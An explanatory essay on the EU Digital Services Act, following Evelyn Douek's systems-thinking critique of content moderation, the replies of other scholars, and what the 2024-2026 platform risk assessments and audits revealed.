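# Evelyn Douek on the EU Digital Services Act and systemic risk regulation

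## The Digital Services Act and Evelyn Douek's part in the debate

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) regulates companies that carry, store or publish what other people put online. It covers web hosts, social networks, app stores and marketplaces, and it binds any company that offers such services in the EU, wherever it is based. Most of the debate about the Act concerns content moderation, meaning the rules, tools and staff a platform uses to remove, limit, label or promote what its users post. The Act gives users rights against individual moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post. It also requires the largest companies to study and reduce "systemic risks", the harms that arise from the way their services work as a whole.

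Evelyn Douek, an Australian legal scholar working in the United States, has commented on the Act since 2022. Her Stanford Law School profile, *Evelyn Douek*, lists her as an Associate Professor of Law. She studied at the University of New South Wales, clerked for Chief Justice Susan Kiefel of the High Court of Australia, and took a doctorate at Harvard in 2022 on the private and public regulation of online speech. According to an earlier Stanford Law School profile, she came to the subject partly by chance through a 2017 Harvard conference on fake news, then began writing about Facebook's plan for an oversight board when few others did. She talks regularly with platforms and regulators, but takes no money for it and signs no nondisclosure agreements. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, called for regulating moderation as a system rather than post by post. Much of her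 commentary on the Act is spoken, some of it on Arbiters of Truth, a podcast series from the legal site Lawfare, and some on her own *Moderated Content*, which she launched at Stanford in 2022 and often presents with Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security. Views from these programmes need to be attributed to the individual speaker. In Patja, Douek and Keller (2022), *Pay Attention to Europe’s Digital Services Act*, for instance, Douek asked the questions and the assessments came from her guest, Daphne Keller, a platform regulation specialist who once worked as a lawyer for Google.

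### Timetable

That episode appeared on 5 May 2022, and Patja and colleagues date the political agreement on the Act to April 2022. The Regulation is dated 19 October 2022 and entered into force on 16 November. Most of its rules have applied since 17 February 2024. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists it as still in force, and the correction published in March 2026 does not change the English text.

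The largest services had to comply sooner. Under Article 92, their duties begin four months after the European Commission, the EU's executive, notifies them that it has designated them as very large. The Commission's list shows that it made the first 19 designations on 25 April 2023, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Wikipedia, Amazon and Google Search, so the Act began to apply to these services in late August 2023. The public did not see any results until the first risk and audit reports came out in late November 2024 (Sullivan, 2025, *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*).

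The list has since grown well beyond social media. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, designating ChatGPT as a search engine. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counts 28 designated services and says the three new ones have until January 2027 to comply.

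### The yearly cycle for the largest services

Designation depends only on size. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission can adjust it if the population changes. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months. The Commission normally uses those numbers but can use other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by withholding them. A service that stays under the threshold for a full year loses the status, as the adult site Stripchat did in May 2025.

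Next comes the risk assessment. Article 34 obliges each very large platform or search engine to identify and analyse the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service, or from the use people make of it. The company must finish the first assessment by the day its duties begin and repeat the exercise at least once a year. It must also carry one out before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. (Meta sent the Commission such an assessment, Sullivan reports, for its planned move from fact-checkers to user-written "Community Notes".) Article 34 sorts the risks into four groups:

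1. the spread of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular human dignity, private life, data protection, freedom of expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

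For each of these risks, the company must consider the influence of its recommender systems, moderation, terms of service, advertising systems and data practices. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as fake accounts, and regional and linguistic differences within the EU.

The list is broad, and its parts can conflict. A platform that deletes aggressively to protect an election may create a risk to freedom of expression, which is also on the list. Only the first group is limited to illegal material; the others can cover lawful speech. The Act also does not define what makes a risk "systemic". As Sullivan points out, the term comes from financial regulation, where it clearly refers to the risk that one bank's failure will threaten the whole financial system. There is no such obvious test online, where the term could mean harm that spreads across several services, or harm to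 a society rather than to a person. The companies declined to choose a definition in their first reports.

Once a company has identified its risks, Article 35 requires it to mitigate them with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, paying particular attention to the measures' effects on fundamental rights. The article lists eleven kinds of measure as suggestions, including redesigning the interface, testing and changing the recommender system, putting more resources into moderation, verifying users' ages and labelling deepfakes. The company normally chooses among them. The Commission may issue guidelines on particular risks, and under a separate crisis procedure it can demand action for up to three months at a time, but the company still chooses the specific measures.

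An outside auditor then checks the work at least once a year, at the company's expense (Article 37). To limit conflicts of interest, the European Union barred audit firms from selling the same client related services in the year before or after the audit, from auditing it for more than ten years in a row, and from taking fees that depend on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the auditor must add recommendations, and the company has one month to set out how it will carry them out or justify why it will not. The audit covers all the duties in Chapter III of the Act, including the users' rights described below, and not just risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for the auditors, is dated 20 October 2023, some two months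 after the first platforms' duties had begun.

Article 42 gives the company three months from receiving the audit report to publish the results of its risk assessment, its mitigation measures, the audit report and its response to the auditor. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages if it sends regulators the complete version and explains the cuts. Because the three months begin only when the audit report arrives, the assessment can be a year old by the time the public reads it. According to Sullivan, the Commission tried to close this gap in November 2024 by stating that companies must publish the current year's reports. Some then released their 2024 assessments a year before the text of the law required it.

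The Commission uses the reports to supervise companies rather than grading each one, and this supervision can escalate. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, lists the usual steps as requests for information, a formal investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision. The company can offer binding commitments as a settlement at any point before that decision. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and it fined X in December 2025. The maximum fine for supplying false or incomplete information is 1% of turnover.

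A company that still does not comply faces daily penalties, though their maximum size is not entirely clear. Article 76 caps them at 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Peers takes this to mean 5% of a year's turnover for each day of default, in which case two days could cost more than the largest possible fine. The wording could also mean 5% of an average day's turnover, which would be far less.

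### What platforms must disclose

The risk reports add to a wider set of transparency duties. All but the smallest intermediaries must report on their moderation at least once a year. They must disclose how many notices of illegal content they received, how long they took to act, what automated tools they used and how often those tools may err, how many users complained, and how many decisions they reversed. Very large services must report every six months and in more detail, including how many people moderate content in each official EU language, what linguistic expertise those moderators have, and how accurate the automated tools are in each language.

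A second source of data is individual moderation decisions. Whenever a platform restricts a user's content or account, it must give the user a statement of reasons and, under Article 24, send the statement without personal data to a public database run by the Commission. Article 39 also requires very large services that carry advertising to keep a searchable repository of their ads. The repository lists each ad's content, sponsor, payer, dates, main targeting criteria and number of people reached, and keeps the entry until a year after the ad last ran.

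Article 40 goes further by giving regulators and researchers access to data that platforms would otherwise keep private. Regulators can demand any data they need to check compliance, and can require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Academic researchers can also get access, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act, and must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests at stake, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only because it does not hold the data or because access would endanger security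 or trade secrets. For data already public on the platform, the conditions are lighter and researchers at non-profit groups also qualify.

### The rights of individual users

The European Union also created procedures for individual posts and users, which apply to far more services than the risk duties do. Every hosting service, whatever its size, must accept notices and give reasons, and every online platform larger than a small enterprise must also run a complaint system and take part in dispute settlement.

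The process can start with a notice under Article 16, which lets anyone report a specific item as illegal by giving its exact location and an explanation. The host must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and tell the sender the outcome. If the notice makes the illegality clear without detailed legal study, the host is treated as knowing about the content, and a host that knows but does not act quickly can lose its protection from liability.

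That encourages removal, and the remaining rights help the person who posted the item contest it. Article 17 entitles users to a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when a service removes or demotes their content, cuts off their payments or suspends their account. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months from the day they learn of the decision to file an internal complaint, free of charge. A person whose notice the platform rejected can also complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not leave to software alone.

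A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body (Article 21), which a national coordinator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform bears the body's fees if the user wins. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding result. The user can also contest the platform's decision in court at any stage. Peers noted in February 2026 that the case law had not yet settled whether users can also sue a very large platform for breaching the Act itself.

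A hypothetical case may help show how these procedures differ from the risk duties. Suppose a platform's automated filter misclassifies harmless Slovak posts and removes ten thousand of them in a month. The ten thousand users affected each get a statement of reasons and six months to complain. Perhaps a few hundred do. Staff review those users' posts one at a time and restore them. All of this happens *ex post*, after the platform has made its mistake, and it helps the users who complained.

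The risk assessment is supposed to work *ex ante*, before anyone has posted anything. The company has to assess whether its moderation system endangers freedom of expression, and whether it does so more in some languages than in others. The accuracy figures for Slovak should reveal the problem, and the remedy would be a better filter or more Slovak-speaking staff. The two sets of rules are connected, since the complaint and reversal figures go into the moderation reports and the auditor has to examine both. But the complaints staff could clear every case on time while the filter kept misclassifying Slovak posts, a problem that falls under the duties in Articles 34 and 35.

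## 2022: How the Act fits Douek's systems approach

Douek wrote *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* while the EU was still negotiating the Act. She posted a first draft in January 2022, titled "Content Moderation as Administration", and the Berkman Klein Center (2022), a Harvard research institute she was affiliated with, announced the published article that December. The first title better reflects her remedies, because she wants regulators to stop treating moderation as a kind of court and to learn from administrative law, which governs how public agencies handle large numbers of decisions.

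### The standard picture

Douek criticizes a view of content moderation that she calls the "standard picture". In this view, a platform's policy team writes rules much as a legislature would, moderators and software apply them to one post after another, and users who disagree can appeal up a hierarchy of reviewers. At Facebook, the last step is the Oversight Board, which the company created to review individual decisions and compared to the US Supreme Court. When Hendrix (2022) interviewed Douek about the draft that March on *The Sunday Show*, she said lawyers find the picture natural because it looks like a First Amendment case, where one speaker fights the state over one act of speech. She added that platforms also encourage it because regulation based on it does not reach far into their business.

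Much moderation happens outside this hierarchy. The writer Cory Doctorow lists Douek's examples in Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a detailed account of the draft. Spam filters delete posts in bulk. Security teams take down networks of accounts for coordinated behaviour, and refuse to explain their methods in case attackers learn from them. Platforms also demote posts without removing them and hand some decisions to outside fact-checkers. Douek told Hendrix that most of what Russian operatives posted around the 2016 US election, including a Bernie Sanders colouring book, was unobjectionable. The problem was that the operatives coordinated their accounts and hid who ran them, which nobody could learn from a single post.

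### Scale, error and appeals

Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021, according to Doctorow. If only 1% of those removals had been mistakes, it would have wrongly removed more than nine million pieces, not counting content it should have removed but missed. A platform can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, but it cannot eliminate both. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and its filter also caught volunteers who were making them. A looser filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeits.

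In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) had already described platforms as moving from "posts-as-trumps", where each post has a near-absolute claim, to balancing interests across the whole system. The right balance can change from week to week. Before elections or expected unrest, Facebook has slowed the spread of posts and enforced its rules more strictly, knowing that it would remove more legitimate speech. Douek thinks this trade-off may be reasonable, but says outsiders have no data to check whether it is.

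Douek calls it "accountability theatre" to respond to unavoidable errors by giving users better ways to correct them, such as notice, reasons, an appeal and a human reviewer. In Doctorow's summary, Douek has four objections. Individual cases reveal little about systemic problems, and appeals do little to fix those problems. Explaining one decision does not explain how the platform designed the system. A remedy for one user can also leave users as a group worse off, for instance by slowing down every other decision.

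Her best evidence comes from an Oversight Board quarterly report, in which appeals from users who wanted their own post restored outnumbered appeals from users who wanted someone else's post removed by about 20 to 1. Douek sees no reason to think that Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts. The ratio supports her narrower point that a company learning from its appeals would be learning from a skewed sample, although it does not measure errors and also depends on how many decisions of each kind users could appeal. Allowing both kinds of appeal does not fix the skew, since the Board already accepted both.

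The Oversight Board took on few of those appeals. It received about 524,000 between October 2020 and June 2021, and had taken on 20 cases when it released that figure, or roughly one for every 26,000 appeals. By March 2022 the Board put the total at more than 1.6 million and cited the numbers as proof of enormous demand for independent review. Demand probably is enormous, but that isn't evidence that appeals make moderation more accurate, and Douek told Hendrix she had seen no such evidence.

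### Douek's remedies

Douek's proposals mostly concern choices that a platform makes before anyone posts. She begins by proposing "a wall" between the people who enforce the rules and the people whose performance depends on growth or political relationships, as banking law requires for some conflicts of interest. Press reports had described Facebook's lobbyists and growth teams interfering with decisions that belonged to its moderators. An appeal might reverse such a decision later, but only for users who appealed. The Act does not require this separation. Its nearest equivalent is the independent compliance function in Article 41, whose officers monitor whether the company obeys the Act and do not moderate posts.

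Douek next proposes annual moderation plans and compliance reports. In its plan, a platform would explain the purpose of its rules, how it will enforce them and what it will do about the risk of enforcing them badly. Writing the plan should force the company to think ahead, and would leave a record for later review. Regulators, the public and other companies could also comment on the plan or learn from it. Douek's favourite example is a prompt that Twitter showed to users who were about to share an article they had not opened. Twitter reported that 40% more people opened the article after seeing the prompt. She would want other platforms and regulators to know about the prompt, but she would not want a law requiring it, because it might not work elsewhere or in five years' time.

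Douek adds quality assurance and auditing because plans are worth little unless someone tests whether the system works. Platforms would disclose where their errors cluster, how well labels and demotion work, and how changes in design affect users' behaviour. She admits that quality in moderation is hard to define, but writes that "[t]he only thing worse than trying to define 'quality' is not trying."

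Her last proposal keeps appeals but combines them. In an aggregated claim, a reviewer examines every adverse decision under one rule over a given period. In the hypothetical Slovak filter case, the reviewer would look at all ten thousand removals together, including those whose authors never complained, and have a fair chance of spotting the fault.

An outside regulator could investigate complaints and penalise a company that failed to make its disclosures. Doctorow liked the paper very much but found the critique "a lot crisper than the recommendations". Douek calls the programme modest and hopes it will produce the knowledge needed to write stricter rules.

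### A split verdict on the Act

In March 2022, when the Act was still a draft, Douek told Hendrix that its risk assessments were a move in the right direction and an improvement on laws from a few years earlier, such as Germany's NetzDG, the 2017 statute on removing illegal posts. The assessments make a company think about its system in advance, as her own plans would.

Douek thought the complaint system repeated the standard picture. One draft allowed appeals for six months, and she doubted that anyone gains much from reconsidering a Facebook post after that long, when "[t]he world's moved on." The final Act kept the six-month period. Her argument is good for a forgotten post but weaker for a suspended account, whose owner may still be losing income or readers months later.

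Her third comment, the most important for the rest of the debate, was that the Act ties its assessments to what she called "substantive risks to society". She would instead have a company assess the risks to "the effective enforcement of a platform's own rules", because it is very hard to evaluate the risk that speech poses to a society, and because she thought a law requiring companies to do so would be unconstitutional in the United States. The constitutional objection does not apply in Europe, where the First Amendment has no force, but the risk is just as hard to evaluate there.

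The two assessments differ widely. Suppose a very large platform bans false statements about when, where and how to vote, and a national election is approaching.

The company first assesses the risk that it will enforce this rule badly. Reviewers check random samples of posts and estimate that 10,000 posts broke the rule last month. The filter removed 9,000 posts, of which 7,500 broke the rule and 1,500 did not, so it missed 2,500. A stricter setting would have caught 9,000 of the posts that broke the rule and missed only 1,000, but it would have wrongly removed 5,000 others. The company can also compare languages and record how long the false posts stayed up. A regulator can then ask whether the sampling was sound, why the filter does worse in Latvian than in German, and whether the company did what it had promised. The regulator does not have to decide whether the rule is a good one. Someone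 must still decide which statements are false and which setting is better, but the company makes those judgements about speech. Douek told Hendrix that the US government could not constitutionally dictate the choice between the two settings.

Now the same platform assesses the risk that its service poses to civic discourse. It can measure how many people saw false voting information, how much abuse candidates received and whether its recommender system ranks the angriest posts higher. Suppose it tests a new recommender and users see 20% fewer hostile political posts, but the lawful posts of a small protest party reach half as many people as before. Some people will conclude that the risk fell because debate is calmer, and others that it rose because an opposition party is harder to hear. Better data will not settle that disagreement. A regulator that rules on whether the new recommender is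 an adequate remedy has to decide how much weight to give lawful political speech. It can avoid that decision only by limiting its review to whether the company ran a proper test and gave its reasons.

This supports Douek's worry, but the example also shows a gap in her alternative. The platform could eliminate the first risk by deleting the rule, because it would then have nothing to enforce badly. The danger to the election would be at least as great as before.

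### Whether a company's own rules can be the yardstick

Eder's *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (2024) gives the fullest argument for keeping risks to society in the law. A platform's terms of service bind users because users agreed to them. But the harms in question also fall on people who never joined, and the terms themselves may cause harm, so Eder concludes that the terms cannot be the standard for judging it. Adopting an anything-goes policy would not release X from its duties under the Act.

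Eder is just as wary as Douek of letting the state set the standard, and compares platforms with factories to explain why. A factory's carbon dioxide emissions are a public matter because they affect everyone, and so is moderation that affects elections or public health. Officials can measure carbon dioxide and set a limit on it, but harm to public debate has no agreed unit, and a government that set the limit would be shaping the debate that decides whether it stays in power. Eder instead proposes a procedural approach in which the Commission would press platforms to consult civil society groups, perhaps through independent councils, and to justify rejecting their advice. Standards would then develop over successive yearly rounds.

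That moves the judgement about speech further from the state, though the Commission would still decide whose advice a platform must answer and whether the answer was good enough. Eder concedes that civil society groups disagree with one another and that the better funded ones tend to be heard, which is why the councils would have to choose between them. Four years after the Act became law, *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) describes it as still leaving open the most basic questions: how to carry out an assessment, which rights to put first and which indicators to trust.

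Douek's stated position only partly addresses the possibility that a platform simply drops the rule, which she did not discuss in the March 2022 interview. She presented enforcement plans as a step towards "more prescriptive rules or industry standards". A company that had to explain its rules in public might also be embarrassed to have none.

### Individual rights as part of the system

Klonick (2023), whose work the article criticises, replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that the standard picture does not exist in the scholarship. Douek builds it from eight works, and Klonick quotes several of them describing the automated, many-sided systems that Douek says they overlook. In her own 2018 article, one of the eight, Klonick wrote that software did the "vast majority" of moderation. She also finds no evidence that scholars, rather than the press or lawmakers themselves, caused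 lawmakers to fixate on individual posts.

Klonick has the stronger argument about the literature, at least for the works she quotes. Her criticism is less effective against Douek's case about legislation, because the Act's complaint procedures exist regardless of who inspired them, and in the interview Douek also blamed the platforms for promoting the picture.

Klonick's second objection is more fundamental: if moderation is a system, appeals are part of it, and a systems thinker should want to know how they affect the rest. She fears that setting the two approaches against each other will undo protections that advocates fought hard to win. The Oversight Board, a fair test of how appeals affect the system, had decided only 17 cases by the time of its first reports but had made more than 75 recommendations to Facebook. Eder describes it as using single cases to push for changes to the whole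 system.

Eder treats the Act's individual remedies and systemic duties as complements. Individual remedies cannot address the design of a recommender system, protect people who do not use the platform, or keep up with the number of automated decisions, and they leave individuals to police large companies. The systemic duties are meant to cover those gaps. Eder also welcomes users' right to challenge demotion, a form of moderation that platforms could previously hide from them.

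Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman go further in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They agree with Douek, whom they quote, that human reviewers could never keep up with the appeals. But they point out that the staff supervision required by Article 20 doesn't have to mean that a person rereads every post. On their reading, experts could examine representative samples and use what they find to correct the software, while people who lose a whole account would get a proper human review. This comes close to Douek's aggregated claims, but under an article of the Act that she had dismissed. Her proposal for such claims already answers part of Klonick's objection, since it uses complaints as evidence about the system. But she told Hendrix that lawmakers should stop prioritizing individual rights.

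### More theatre, and more power over speech

Klonick doubts that annual plans would be any less theatrical than appeals. She cites Ethan Bernstein's finding that closer observation of factory workers can make them better at hiding what they do, and expects some of the disclosures Douek proposes to have the same effect on platforms. Ari Waldman, who praised the draft in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, likewise warned of managerialism and performance. Daphne Keller raised a related doubt about the Act itself in *The DSA’s Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), where she questioned the hope that enough rules and procedures can make the governance of messy human behaviour calculable.

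Douek agrees that disclosure can be useless. She told Hendrix that she had read many transparency reports full of removal counts and was "none the wiser" about how well Facebook enforced its rules. She asks for better information, such as the distribution of errors. This would make the numbers more informative, but it would not expose a company that writes an impressive plan and carries on as before, which only an outsider with access to the underlying data could detect.

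Klonick's most serious objection is that letting the enforcing agency police the "quality" of moderation without defining it would give officials unchecked power over citizens' speech, in the part of the system that the public sees least. Douek had ruled out the most direct form of such control, telling Hendrix that the US government could not set error rates. But Klonick quotes the article as anticipating "more specific standards and mandates", and Douek's 2022 statements do not settle how far those could go before they reached the same constitutional limit.

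Griffin is concerned about who gets to define a risk. In *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, she notes a strong consensus that disinformation is among the most important risks on the Act's ambiguous list. She sees such a consensus as a product of politics. Harm to children's mental health is real, for example, but one campaigner will blame exclusionary beauty standards, another addictive design, and a third any mention of gay or transgender people. There is no neutral way to decide between these explanations, and companies and state bodies have the most resources to make their own version prevail.

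Douek and Griffin agree on a good deal. Both doubt that anyone can assess risks to society objectively, and Griffin has separately argued that a regime centred on individual rights fails to address collective problems. But they disagree about the company's role. Douek accepts platforms as the frontline decision-makers for the foreseeable future, because the alternative is a government that writes the rules of speech. Griffin objects that a company managing its own risks will take its business model as given. No platform is likely to conclude that it should stop using its users' data to target advertisements. An assessment of one service also will not show what happens when every large platform bans the same lawful sexual content and its authors have nowhere else to post it. Douek's narrower assessment, which would cover only how well a platform enforces its own rules, would be even less likely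 to address such questions.

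## 2022 to 2026: Doubts about audits and what the published reports show

Auditing was one of Douek's proposals, and in June 2022 she discussed it on an episode of *Arbiters of Truth* with Colleen Honigsberg, a Stanford law professor who studies corporate and securities law. According to the episode notes, Lawfare's *Bringing in the Content Moderation Auditors* (2022), platforms in an opaque industry were reporting their moderation figures voluntarily, and outsiders could hardly tell how far to trust them. The two discussed how auditors work, what had gone well and badly in other fields, and whether auditing would be a useful tool for regulating moderation. The notes give no conclusion from either of them.

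Douek had stated her own doubts more plainly that March. She told Hendrix that transparency reports are expensive to produce, yet Facebook and YouTube "love them" and write newspaper articles urging lawmakers to require them of everyone. The reports left her "none the wiser", and she had looked hard for how often TikTok removes posts because of a fact-check but could not find out. An audit can settle whether a platform's figures are correct, but readers may still learn nothing important from correct figures.

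### What EY checked for Meta

Meta had published the first independent audit of its moderation figures a few weeks before the episode. In the company's announcement of the results, *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Sarang wrote that "no company should grade its own homework". Meta chose the accounting firm EY to examine the Facebook and Instagram figures for the last quarter of 2021.

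In an opinion printed in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY concluded that Meta had stated the figures fairly under criteria Meta had specified. EY said it gave no assurance about Meta's enforcement policies, or about how the company identifies, labels and acts on posts that break its rules.

Meta acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech on Facebook that quarter and reported a "proactive rate" of 95.9%. This rate is the share of those pieces that Meta found before a user reported them, though a hurried reader could mistake it for the share of all hate speech that Meta catches. Because the calculation excludes posts that nobody caught, Meta could miss most of the hate speech on Facebook and still report the same rate.

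Meta's "prevalence" figure comes closer to what Douek wanted. At least two reviewers label each item in a sample of what users saw, and a third settles disagreements. By this measure, two or three of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of hate speech. But the reviewers apply Meta's definition of hate speech, and EY gave no assurance about the labelling. If Meta narrowed the definition, the figure would fall even if people saw the same content.

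One line of the audited data supports Douek's view of appeals. Meta acted on 1.2 billion pieces of spam on Facebook, users appealed about 21,600 of those decisions, and Meta restored 54.1 million pieces. It must have restored nearly all of them without an appeal, presumably because it found faults in its own filters. The outside check on that number has some value, but readers still cannot tell from it what went wrong with the filters or how long the posts were missing.

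### Checking a process, a number or a harm

TikTok's Daily Screen Time tool lets minors and their parents set a limit on daily use. An auditor could confirm that the tool exists and that TikTok has documented its reasons for offering it. With more work, the auditor could check that TikTok has correctly counted the teenagers who use it. Neither check would show whether the tool reduces the time those teenagers spend on TikTok or makes them better off. To find out, someone would have to compare them with similar teenagers who do not have the tool, preferably in an experiment.

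TikTok's first risk assessment and audit under the Act did not address whether its time-management tool works, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*. Yet documents released in US litigation show that TikTok's teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. The institute wants companies to include user surveys and aggregated results from their product experiments in their risk assessments. That seems a modest request, since the companies already run the experiments.

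The platform also chooses and pays its auditor under Article 37. A company does the same when it has its accounts audited, but its auditor can check the accounts against standards the company did not write. Article 34 came with no such standards, so auditors had to decide how much of the standard-setting to do themselves.

### The first round of audits

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. According to Holznagel's review of most of the reports, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the firms mostly declined to interpret the DSA's requirements themselves. For Facebook, EY copied the text of each article into the report as its "audit criteria" and added any definitions Meta had for the terms. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

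This left Meta defining its own duties. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold is seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user regionally for 24 hours. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient, but could not find anywhere that EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The audit did at least publish this threshold and Facebook's 72-hour standard for deciding complaints in a "timely" way, so regulators and users can now challenge both.

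Holznagel also expected auditors to try the services themselves on a phone. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that this setting was "non-sticky" on Facebook and Instagram, meaning that the user's choice did not last. EY raised no objection to the setting. Under Germany's NetzDG, by contrast, testers had sent platforms batches of notices and tracked how the platforms handled them.

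Where EY did test, its samples were small. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) reports that EY drew 25 cases from any population above 250, and extended the sample to at least 40 if it found an exception. If a platform gets a step wrong 5% of the time, the chance that 25 random cases contain no error is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample of 25 rules out only error rates above about 11%.

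That may be good enough for an automatic receipt, which the software either sends or does not, but it is a poor way to test moderation, where accuracy varies with language and subject. If Slovak posts made up 1% of the platform's removals, a random sample of 25 removals would have a 78% chance of containing none of them, in which case it could not reveal the faulty Slovak filter described earlier.

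Sekwenz and colleagues propose stratified sampling, in which the auditor draws a separate sample for each language, country or type of content. At least two people would label every item using a codebook written for the risk being audited. The auditor would report how often they agreed, and a team of experts would resolve their disagreements. The auditor would also sample content from before and after moderation, since a sample of what remains online would miss content the platform wrongly removed. Some companies already do part of this. In its risk assessment, Snapchat described daily random samples with a stated margin of error, whereas Meta mentioned only "continuous testing".

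Better sampling would have caught the Slovak filter, but it would help less with civic discourse, because someone must first decide what counts as harm to an election and write the codebook. Sekwenz and colleagues acknowledge that such risks need specially designed codebooks. Douek's narrower assessment avoids that problem, but it would also require an auditor to relabel posts independently, which EY had not done for Meta in 2022.

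The auditors were most cautious about the systemic risks. EY inspected the scores and thresholds YouTube had used to rate each risk, but Holznagel saw no sign that EY had questioned them or formed its own view of what the risks were. EY also disclaimed any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. The Commission's rules for auditors require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts". Holznagel argues that research, press coverage and whistleblowers have already given plenty of reason to doubt recommender systems.

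The companies' own assessments had a similar gap. Article 34 requires them to examine the design of their services, but many kept to the standard picture and wrote mainly about what users post. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that Snap devoted seven pages to physical and mental well-being without considering how its Quick Add feature, which recommended adults to minors, could lead to unwanted contact. YouTube considered how its design might contribute to behavioural addiction in children, but did not say whether its time limits reduce it.

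### X changes its auditor

Auditors reached no conclusion on some of the companies' duties. EY withheld its conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main ones on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. KPMG skipped six for TikTok. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition of large audit firms, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Fear of liability is probably a better explanation, since an auditor who clears a company could be embarrassed or held liable if the Commission later fines it.

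X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, issued conclusions even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said that a separate assessment of data risks existed, but did not give it to FTI.

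FTI also criticised how X assessed "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their spread. X had counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk, but FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving those posts up created risk. An auditor can make that criticism without deciding which posts should stay up, so the difficulty of judging speech does not fully excuse the other audit firms.

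X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert concludes that X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. The change does not prove X's motive, because the Act lets companies change auditors and AliExpress did so too. But it shows that a platform can get rid of an unwelcome opinion by changing auditors, and that the Act does not discourage this.

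### The 2025 and 2026 reports

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% in the second round of audits, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the Act, describes the trend as steady improvement. But the positive, negative and "positive with comments" opinions add up to 100%, so the figures exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor who replaces a negative opinion with no opinion therefore improves the figures. X had no negative opinions on individual duties in the second round, but BDO still gave it a negative overall verdict because of the number of open investigations. EY, in the same position with Facebook and Instagram, gave no overall verdict.

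Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall verdict in 2025. They failed services most often on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to promptly tell people who report content what it decided and how they can contest the decision; 43% of the reports contained a negative opinion on that point. Complaint handling was another weak area. An auditor can assess these duties by checking whether a message was sent and what it contained. So far, auditing has been more useful for the individual procedures that Douek considered theatre than for the systemic duties that she welcomed.

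KPMG found more mature procedures on systemic risk, but also one of the highest numbers of "positive with comments" opinions. It attributes these to the law's broad and subjective wording. The civil liberties group Liberties compared what companies wrote about elections and civic discourse in the two rounds and found "no meaningful evolution". Even so, Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, calls the reports rare documents in which technology companies publicly confront the risks they may pose to society.

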